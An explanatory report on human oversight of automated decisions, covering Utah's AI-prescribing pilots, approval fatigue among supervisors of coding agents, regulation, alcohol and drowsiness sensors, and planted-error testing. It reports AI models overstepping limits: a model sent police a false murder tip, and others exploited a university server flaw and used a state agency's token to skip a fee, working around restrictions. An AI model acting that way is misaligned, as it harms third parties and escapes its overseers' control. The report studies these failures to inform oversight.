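A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For roughly the next 500, doctors review prescriptions after the AI issues them. They do this daily and later check a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). According to the state's own description, however, two doctors must approve each early prescription, and the final stage requires a monthly audit of at least 10 percent of cases.

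The state also says that a pilot like Nolla's cannot leave the first stage until doctors agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time and the AI has not missed any condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases, which would narrowly meet the agreement requirement. Doctronic would fail that requirement on its 91 percent figure and meet it on its 97 percent figure, so the result depends on how the state defines agreement.

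### What 100 or 500 cases can show

Suppose doctors find no serious error in the first 100 cases. The AI might still make serious errors and simply have been lucky so far. If every case has the same chance *p* of a serious error, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

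*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, or about 3 percent for 100 cases. An AI that erred seriously in one of every 34 prescriptions, on average, would still have a 5 percent chance of completing the first stage without a serious error.

The last column of this table shows how likely reviewers would be to see at least one serious error if the AI made one in every 1,000 cases.

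| Cases reviewed | Upper bound if doctors find no serious error | Chance of encountering an error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 10% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase, for each group of medicines) | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 (Nolla's second stage) | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases, as originally agreed) | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

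These thresholds can therefore expose an AI that is often wrong, but not one that makes a dangerous mistake only occasionally. An AI with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about 100 serious errors in 100,000 prescriptions, but Nolla's second stage would more likely than not include no serious errors. Doctors would have to review about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 1 in 10,000.

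Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If reviewers noticed only half, the bounds would roughly double. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that the software stays the same, but Doctronic may change its software. The company's doctors judged the AI overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases it declined to renew, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune it to approve more. Approvals from before such a change would be weaker evidence about the new version.

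Some harms also appear only after a doctor's review, such as a patient's bad reaction three weeks later to a prescription that looked reasonable. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients should help find such cases.

Doctors make mistakes too, so an upper bound of 0.6 percent does not mean that the AI is worse than they are. The office expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and with each other. Comparing those rates is useful for everyday decisions, but comparing rare harms would take many more patients.

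### Doctors' objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board said it had learned of the pilot only after it began. Officials refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This was a good answer for the first phase, but the board was worried about later phases, which would allow the AI to authorise renewals on its own. The office has since formed a working group with the board.

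The American College of Physicians opposes letting AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. It argues that a request for more medicine can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication. John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Fortune that even a small error rate could cause real harm at scale.

In its proposal, Doctronic responds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. It also points out that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video consultation. Nolla hopes that handling routine acne will leave dermatologists more time for patients who may have skin cancer.

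The AI's questions may well be a more thorough check than the signature of a doctor who hasn't reviewed the prescription, but they are less clearly an improvement on a doctor who knows the patient and has the full medical record. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing records, and the presentation to the medical board lists improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

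The argument about access is plausible but unproven. Three months into the Doctronic pilot, the office had no robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them later. A small risk of a wrong renewal may be worth taking for a patient who would otherwise run out of medicine, but it is harder to justify for someone who could easily have seen a doctor that week.

### Whose name is on the prescription

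Every AI prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, even in the later stages, when that doctor may never see the case. The office says this provides "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. Doctronic's agreement contradicts the second claim, because it waives professional discipline for a doctor who is involved only as the named prescriber.

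The waiver is fair to doctors, who should not lose their licences over decisions they never saw. But it makes the name on the prescription weak evidence that anyone will be held responsible for a mistake, so the company's own liability matters more. The main terms of Doctronic's agreement do not mention insurance, but the company says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI.

A doctor's name may not satisfy federal law either. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive only their own requirements. She asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law allows anyone other than a licensed human to prescribe these treatments.

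A bill in Congress would settle the second question. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced that January, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and has not become law. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes first. Even if it passed, Utah's agreements would meet only the requirement for state authorisation.

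### Review that is meant to shrink

Utah uses doctors' review of AI prescriptions both to protect patients and to gather evidence, and it expects to need less review as the evidence accumulates. California uses test drivers in self-driving cars in a similar way, but counts miles rather than patients. Utah's approach also spares doctors from indefinitely approving thousands of nearly identical renewals, which would tempt them to approve without reading.

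If a patient in a pilot like Nolla's suffers a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every case. This rule matters most in the final stage, because reviewing a random 10 percent of cases would miss about nine in ten serious errors. The state would rely heavily on patients and pharmacists to report harm.

The early stages would provide better evidence if some doctors decided each case before seeing the AI's answer, so that automation bias didn't inflate the agreement rate. The number of cases required should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A few hundred may be enough for an acne cream, but the state should require thousands before it lets an AI renew blood thinners unchecked.

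## People who approve the actions of software agents

A software agent is an AI system that uses software tools to reach a goal. It might read files, run commands, fill in web forms or send messages, checking the result of each step before choosing the next, and it can work for hours. Someone who supervises an agent may have to judge almost anything a person can do at a computer, whereas a doctor in one of Utah's pilots judges only whether a patient should get a particular medicine.

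Few laws specify who must supervise a software agent or what condition that person must be in. Companies and users have mostly decided this for themselves.

### Approving, interrupting or checking afterwards

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, let the agent work while staying close enough to interrupt, or check the results later. Only approval in advance guarantees a chance to prevent an action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. Someone who plans to interrupt has to notice the problem in time, which is hard when an agent takes several actions a minute. Checking later is too late to stop an email, but it can catch a bug before it reaches customers.

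Most people mix these approaches. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani writes that the most common arrangement in software engineering is to give an agent a limited task and stay nearby while it supplies evidence such as passing tests and screenshots. *Running auto mode in production*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. When Claude reviews other people's code on his behalf, he goes back to reading each item himself.

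### Forty approval prompts an hour

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a shop's website sometimes charges customers twice. The agent reads the payment code, adds a line that records each charge, runs the tests, installs a missing package, changes the code and runs the tests again. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally showed an approval prompt for every file change and command under its default settings. In a busy spell, the developer might see a prompt every 90 seconds.

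A developer who gets 40 approval prompts an hour will spend half the hour on them if they take 45 seconds to work out what each command would do, but only two minutes if they click after three seconds. The developer who clicks quickly gets far more done, and on most days nothing goes wrong, but a command that empties a temporary folder can look almost identical to one that empties the folder above it.

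This developer is at the controls, is probably well qualified and has complete authority to refuse. But people in this position tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The cause differs a little from that of the vigilance decrement, because Mackworth's participants had almost nothing to respond to, whereas the developer responds constantly to requests that should nearly always be approved.

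### How many dangerous commands people catch

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The security newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93 percent and argues that many of these approvals are not meaningful reviews. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most commands are safe and an attentive person would approve them too. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is stronger evidence. People have a reason to read a plan because it arrives once and covers many steps. However, they may reject one because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous.

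Anthropic also measured attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a test environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI check that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89 percent).

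| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row shows what a person would have added to the classifier. Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 at the rate they caught dangerous commands in general, so the ones the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A person who saw only the few commands whose classification was uncertain might do better, because they would have fewer prompts to read.

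Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. At 40 prompts an hour, a developer would reach 50 in an hour and a quarter. Fatigue may not explain all of the difference, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that a developer gets 240 prompts a day. A developer who catches 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands would let through about one a week. The classifier would let one through every seven or eight weeks.

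Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose own database was at risk. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half. The classifier, even after Anthropic had strengthened it, missed 7 percent of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, designed to get past it.

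Studies of older kinds of prompt suggest that people's attention to them depends heavily on how often they appear. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17 percent of participants paid attention to an app's permission requests when installing it. But in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, and about a quarter of Chrome's. Browsers show these warnings only when there is a specific reason to suspect the site, whereas every app asked for permissions.

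### How habits change with experience

Anthropic studied real Claude Code sessions in February 2026. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which reproduces the main findings, experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. A summary on the site jc-aiwiki reports that the share of sessions in which the agent ran without asking rose from about 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent among those with at least 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from 5 percent to about 9 percent.

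These users seem to have moved from approving actions to watching the agent, which may be a better use of their attention. Some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals that a newer user would have made at a prompt. The figures also don't measure whether users interrupt at the right moments. A developer will notice an agent fixing the wrong bug but may miss that it has just copied a password into a public file.

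According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks disabled. About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain commands run without an approval prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A law that required approval of every action would therefore have to stop users from changing their own settings, and they would again face the prompts they had tried to avoid.

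In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and small-team users of Claude Code. Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. A person can answer a question like this much more easily than they can approve 40 commands an hour, because it is rare, specific and clearly important. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

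### A false murder tip that nobody saw

Some agents run with nobody they can ask for approval. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page came from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about killings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's entry in the tip form, which claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

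Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Nobody at the company noticed the false tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. The police learned of it on 7 October and called the delay "unacceptable". The only safeguard that worked was on the police's website, which, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

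Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip along with several other cases, which it said had "minimal real-world impact". In one, a more powerful model needed a tool on a university's website for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. The model found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. In another, during a researcher's statistics project, a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

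Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. It excludes the tip from that group because the model seems to have only been producing example content.

A person approving each action would very likely have stopped the tip, since anyone can see that an invented witness statement should not go to the police. The database query would have been harder to judge, because it looked routine and the approver would have needed to know where the token came from and whether the researcher had any right to use it. Competence matters more in a case like this, although the approver would still have to read the request.

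Anthropic kept transcripts, so someone could have caught the tip the next morning. Instead, most of the cases surfaced in a review that began in July and focused at first on cybersecurity tests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Uber similarly failed to watch the footage it had of its safety drivers. Rijo also notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot tell how rare they are.

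Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring works. Its new tools blocked every case it described, but that is a weak test because the company built them after seeing those cases.

### What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer

Even in Europe, no human oversight rule would have required anyone to approve the police tip. The EU AI Act's oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit or policing.

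Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot unexpected behaviour and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article mentions automation bias, but requires only that the design let overseers "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

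Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is more complete than most fit-human requirements because it covers authority as well as qualifications. It doesn't mention sobriety or tiredness, or limit how many decisions one person may oversee. A regulator could argue that someone with three seconds to review each decision lacks the necessary support.

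Article 14(5) has the strictest rule. If a system identifies someone from a distance, for example by matching a face in a crowd, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where it deems the requirement disproportionate. If each person accepted one false match in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in 25. But two people who look at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistake, just as the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who can see the first one's answer adds much less.

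These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley explains that an amending regulation, published in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields. The deadline is 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by its deadline is generally exempt unless its design materially changes, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

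These rules don't cover most software agents. A coding agent that works on a shop's website is not high-risk, and neither is one that books travel or answers email. An agent that ranks job applicants is covered. One that only converts their CVs into a common format might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but its maker would still have to register it.

The Act also required organisations to ensure that their staff understood the AI they used, a broader duty that covered the supervisors of ordinary agents. The July amendment softened this duty. The Commission and member states must now support organisations in developing that understanding, and Cooley expects organisations to face a lighter burden of proof.

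### Singapore's checkpoints and California's reviewers

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a January 2026 announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), tells organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data and to define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the framework also recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring to counter automation bias.

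The framework is voluntary, but it fits the evidence better than a rule that requires approval of every action. An organisation could require approval before an agent deletes records, moves money or submits a form to a public authority, and let it run tests without approval. Choosing these checkpoints in advance is difficult. For example, Anthropic's list of forbidden actions was a reasonable attempt, but it left out web forms.

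California has two laws that describe the human reviewer. SB 1120 requires a licensed clinician to decide insurance refusals. The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions are broader, covering jobs, housing, loans and other significant matters, and businesses that already use such software must comply by January 2027. The regulations apply when software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A business can avoid them by involving a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This gives businesses a good reason to employ a competent reviewer, but also a reason to claim that a hurried reviewer qualifies.

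### Licences for trading algorithms

The nearest existing licence for supervising software agents comes from finance, where automated systems have placed orders for decades. *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016), from FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms, requires anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm to pass the Series 57 exam and register as a securities trader. The requirement took effect in January 2017 and also covers anyone who supervises that work from day to day.

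FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one registered person who understands both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the resulting algorithm will comply with the rules. Junior developers don't have to register. If a firm buys a finished algorithm and doesn't modify it, the employee who monitors its performance must still be registered.

The rule covers only systems that can generate or route orders. A program that suggests trades for a person to place is exempt. Lawmakers could separate software agents from chatbots in the same way, since a chatbot that drafts a false tip does no harm until someone sends it.

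EU rules focus more on what happens when an algorithm goes wrong. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires trading firms to employ enough staff with the skills to manage their systems, and to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must also be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. An equivalent control for software agents would revoke an agent's passwords and network access everywhere at once but, like cancelling orders, would not undo completed actions.

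### Should an agent's supervisor have to be sober?

A drunk or exhausted person will probably approve an agent's actions even more carelessly than a sober, rested one. An employee who supervises an agent with access to a hospital's records or a bank's payments could harm thousands of people by approving one harmful action. Employers already control who does this work and when, so they could set an alcohol limit and restrict the length of shifts, as airlines do.

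Such a rule would be unworkable if it applied to everyone who uses an agent. Millions of people use agents at home, where no officer could test them, so the authorities would usually learn of a breach only after something had gone wrong. By then, what the agent did would usually matter more than its user's blood alcohol level. It is also unclear whose sobriety would count. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished code in the morning. Requiring a sober person to be present would mean hiring someone to watch the agents overnight, even though the code is not used until an engineer has read it.

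Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, even though they were professionals in a paid study and presumably sober. Preventing drunk people from supervising agents would do little about the much larger number of sober people who approve commands without reading them.

A competence rule has better prospects if it applies to few people. An exam for every user would go out of date within months and would not make anyone read approval prompts. FINRA's approach suggests registering the people who decide what an agent may do without asking, at least when it can take irreversible actions on other people's systems. In the Philadelphia case, whoever wrote the test instructions most needed to be competent. An exam could not guarantee that this person would think of web forms, but naming someone responsible for the agent's limits makes it more likely that somebody will look for gaps.

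*Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (ypyl, 2026) reports that Anthropic's February study recommends that policymakers make it easier for people to intervene instead of imposing rigid controls. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents can work without interruption, but the evidence on approval prompts supports its recommendation. That evidence isn't a reason against registering the people who set an agent's limits, because they do that work before the agent starts.

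FINRA's notice states that a firm remains responsible for what its algorithm does, whoever built it. A rule for agents would need the same provision. Otherwise, a company could ask an employee to approve hundreds of commands a day, then blame them for approving one they should have refused.

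## How a person's fitness can be checked

Most requirements for a fit human rely on a licence or medical certificate. Some add an alcohol test, and new cars increasingly have a camera pointed at the driver's face. These methods measure different things at different times, and each can fail a fit person or pass an unfit one. Few requirements test people as directly as Anthropic did when it changed an approval prompt to a dangerous command to see how carefully people read such prompts.

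### Licences and medical certificates

Credentials keep out people who never learned to drive, fly or read a mammogram, which no breath test or camera can do.

The main weakness of credentials is that they can be out of date. American states typically renew driving licences every four to eight years, often without another driving test. Even airline captains' regular medicals cannot predict most incapacitations. Authorities can update a credential between renewals, as California does by monitoring test drivers' records, but an offence appears on the record only after the police have caught the driver.

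### Breath tests and ignition interlocks

A breath test measures alcohol at the moment the person blows. American devices assume that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* (Pirooz, Allen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the real ratio varies between people, from about 1,100 to 3,000. At those extremes, two people with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent would get readings of about 0.15 and 0.06 percent. Most errors should be much smaller. Alcohol left in the mouth can also raise a reading for 15 to 20 minutes after a drink.

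An ignition interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's starter. Courts and licensing authorities order interlocks for people convicted of drunk driving. The devices typically stop the car from starting if the test shows a blood alcohol level above 0.02 percent. Many also require further tests during the journey, because the driver could start drinking on the way or get a sober friend to take the first test.

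Interlocks work well while they are in the car. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder et al., 2011) reviewed 15 studies and found that drivers with interlocks were typically about two-thirds less likely to be rearrested than similar offenders without them. The difference largely disappeared after the devices were removed. Interlocks seem to prevent drunk trips without changing drivers' habits.

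### Measuring alcohol without asking the driver to blow

Few sober drivers would accept having to blow into a tube before every trip. Since 2008, NHTSA and a coalition of car makers have been developing alcohol sensors that don't require this, through the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS) programme.

The breath sensor draws in air near the driver and shines infrared light through it. Alcohol and carbon dioxide absorb different wavelengths, so the sensor can measure both. Exhaled breath is about 5 percent carbon dioxide, while ordinary air contains very little. If the sample has a tenth of the carbon dioxide in pure breath, it is about one part breath to nine parts cabin air, so the software multiplies the alcohol reading by ten.

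Pirooz and colleagues tested four versions of the sensor on 70 volunteers, who drank measured doses of alcohol in a laboratory. A pump drew blood every few minutes while the volunteers breathed out towards the sensors. Across about 9,000 pairs of readings, the correlation between the sensor and the blood test was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

This result is promising, but a correlation doesn't show how often the sensors would be wrong about a driver. The volunteers' blood alcohol ranged from zero to 0.22 percent, and getting a high correlation over such a wide range is easier than telling 0.07 from 0.09. The sensors also tended to read too high. On the study's fitted line, a reading of 0.080 percent corresponded to an average blood level of about 0.074, so a car that relied on the uncorrected reading would stop some drivers who were under the limit. The researchers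 could correct for this average difference, but not for the scatter around it.

The volunteers were also healthy, mostly under 32, and seated in front of the sensor, and they were told to exhale towards it. Conditions in a car may be different. For example, a sober driver may be facing the window while carrying three drunk passengers.

Nearly 30 percent of study participants said they felt safe to drive when they were at the legal limit. A sensor would therefore be worth having, because a rule that asks supervisors to judge their own sobriety would depend on people who may misjudge it.

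The DADSS programme expects to have a fully passive breath sensor around the end of 2026, with licensing to manufacturers from early 2027, according to its status page. A second sensor, which shines a laser into the driver's skin on contact, has worked in the laboratory, but the programme suspended work on it in April 2025 because of funding delays.

### A 2021 law that still has no standard

In November 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new passenger cars that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The technology could measure blood alcohol, infer impairment from how the person drives, or do both, but it would have to work passively, so an ordinary interlock would not qualify. NHTSA had until November 2024 to issue the standard, with a possible extension of up to three years.

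It asked the public for information in January 2024 but had not formally proposed a rule by late October 2026, according to *Kill-Switch Update* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate. Opponents worry about surveillance and about cars that will not move in an emergency. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268–164 against defunding the rule, according to *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (Hoodline, 2026).

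NHTSA's February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), says that error rates around the legal limit were still "unacceptably high". NHTSA knew of no production car that could passively measure whether a driver's blood alcohol was at or above 0.08 percent. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) says that passive technology "already exists today". The two statements are compatible because prototypes exist, but a safety standard needs a product that manufacturers can install and a test that every compliant car can pass. NHTSA is developing that test, including a device that imitates a drunk person's breath.

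Deciding how the car should respond is also difficult. A car that detects alcohol before setting off can stay parked, but if it detects alcohol at motorway speed, stopping in the lane could cause a crash. A car with good automation might be able to pull over safely, although a Level 2 system is designed to operate with a fit person supervising it.

The delay matters because crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or higher killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30 percent of all US road deaths. But NHTSA has good reason to insist on accuracy, because even if a sensor is nearly always right, most of the drivers it stops could be under the limit.

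### Most alarms can be false

Suppose the driver is drunk on 50 out of 10,000 car trips, and a sensor gives the right answer 99 percent of the time for both drunk and sober drivers.

| | Drunk driver | Sober driver |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor raises an alarm | About 50 | About 100 |
| Sensor lets the car go | Fewer than 1 | About 9,850 |
| Total trips | 50 | 9,950 |

The sensor detects nearly every drunk driver, but two of every three drivers it stops are sober. This is because it wrongly stops 1 percent of sober drivers, and sober drivers outnumber drunk ones 199 to 1.

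Drunk driving is rarer than this on American roads. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year, or about one episode per 1,800 trips. At that rate, only about one alarm in 19 from the same sensor would be correct. A sensor that was right 99.9 percent of the time would still stop about 227 million sober trips a year, along with nearly all of the 127 million drunk ones. NHTSA gives a lower estimate of the errors at that accuracy, "millions to tens of millions". It doesn't show its calculation, but may be counting only the new cars that would have the sensor at first.

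In the example, an alarm still raises the chance that the driver is drunk from one in 200 to one in three, which is enough to justify a proper breath test but not to leave someone stranded. If a second test were also 99 percent accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would clear all but about one of the 100 sober drivers and catch 49 of the 50 drunk ones. It would be less likely to correct mistakes with a shared cause, such as alcohol vapour from hand sanitiser.

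The calculation also shows why interlocks suit convicted drivers, who are more likely to drive drunk. If 500 of the 10,000 trips had a drunk driver, about five alarms in six would be correct.

With a real sensor, a driver who has drunk nothing is much less likely to register 0.08 percent than one who is at 0.07, so many false alarms would affect people who had been drinking but were just under the limit. That makes the errors less troubling, but they could still keep someone who is legally fit to drive from getting to hospital.

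### What a camera can tell from the eyes

Cameras can check for drowsiness and distraction, which alcohol sensors miss. The usual measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids are at least 80 percent closed. An infrared camera finds the eyes in each frame, and software estimates how far the lids cover the pupils. Many researchers treat a PERCLOS of about 15 percent, or nine seconds in a minute, as drowsy.

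Dinges and colleagues tested PERCLOS, a measure of eyelid closure, in the 1990s by keeping volunteers awake for 42 hours and repeatedly timing their reactions. It tracked lapses of attention more closely than the other measures in the study, which included brain waves and head movements. But it needs a minute or so of data, and drooping eyelids are a fairly late sign of sleepiness. It suits a driver who is gradually becoming sleepy better than one who must respond to a takeover request within ten seconds.

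The software measures gaze by combining the angle of the head with the position of the pupil to work out whether the person is looking at the road, a mirror or their lap. Since July 2026, all new cars in the European Union have needed a system that warns drivers who look down for more than 3.5 seconds above 50 kilometres per hour, or 6 seconds at lower speeds. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also gives credit for detecting a driver who keeps glancing away, for example for a total of 10 of the last 30 seconds.

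UN Regulation No. 157, the standard for Level 3 lane keeping, requires less because the driver may look away. The car must detect at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as a blink or a deliberate head movement. This check would detect a driver who was fast asleep but could miss one who was drunk, because a drunk person can still blink and turn their head.

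The EU has also required a drowsiness warning in all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers can base it on steering instead of a camera, and the technical rules accept a system that detects a little over 40 percent of drowsy drivers in the manufacturer's own trial. Such a system is useful for prompting drivers to take a break, but the absence of a warning is very weak evidence that a driver is awake.

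In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent tester, rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated driving systems, including how well they noticed a driver who was looking down or holding a phone. It rated 11 poor and none good. The ratings also cover, for example, how the car responds when the driver ignores a warning, so they don't measure the cameras' accuracy alone.

Even a perfect gaze tracker would record some drivers as attentive when they were not prepared to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), drivers on a test track supervised a car that steered itself very reliably until it met an obstacle it would not avoid. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. Some had apparently come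 to expect that the car would deal with it.

### Testing people with planted errors

A more direct check is to plant an error and see whether the person catches it. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the picture removed.

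In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how many planted images are needed to distinguish a screener's skill from luck. They analysed 1.2 million such images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 3 percent of bags contained one.

They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them and not chance. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

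*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Doubling the test from 100 images to 200 raises reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. Researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a poor score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Over the whole study, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 481 images on average, more than many screeners saw in six months.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners who had scored better on planted images were more likely to catch the items. Overall, screeners found 79 percent of the real items, compared with more than 90 percent of planted images in the later years. Some planted images are too easy to spot because they look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022) describes objects that seem to float in a bag or pass through the heel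 of a shoe. The scores are therefore better for comparing people, or the same person at different times, than for estimating how many real bombs would get through.

Planted images can also show how long a person should work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which detection under a high workload began to fall after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on. EU rules let screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

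Insurers could use the same method on doctors who review refusals by adding requests that clearly deserve approval. If Cigna had planted 1 percent of the claims in its system, the doctor who refused about 60,000 in a month would have seen about 600 planted ones, more than enough to show whether she was reading them. A company could also plant dangerous commands among a software agent's approval prompts. If 1 percent were planted, a developer who saw 240 prompts a day would see 100 planted ones in about two months of work.

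The method is slower for people who review fewer cases. If 2 percent of mammograms were planted, a radiologist who reads only the American minimum of 960 in two years would see about 19 planted ones in that time, and would need about a decade to see 100. A clinic could measure its radiologists as a group much sooner. It could also give them a separate test, but radiologists who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

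Planting errors takes up reviewers' time, and someone has to keep producing realistic ones. In medicine, they should come from cases whose correct answer is known, such as mammograms followed by a biopsy. The system must also remove every planted item before it can do harm, since a fake refusal could reach a patient, and a planted command could delete real files if a reviewer approved it.

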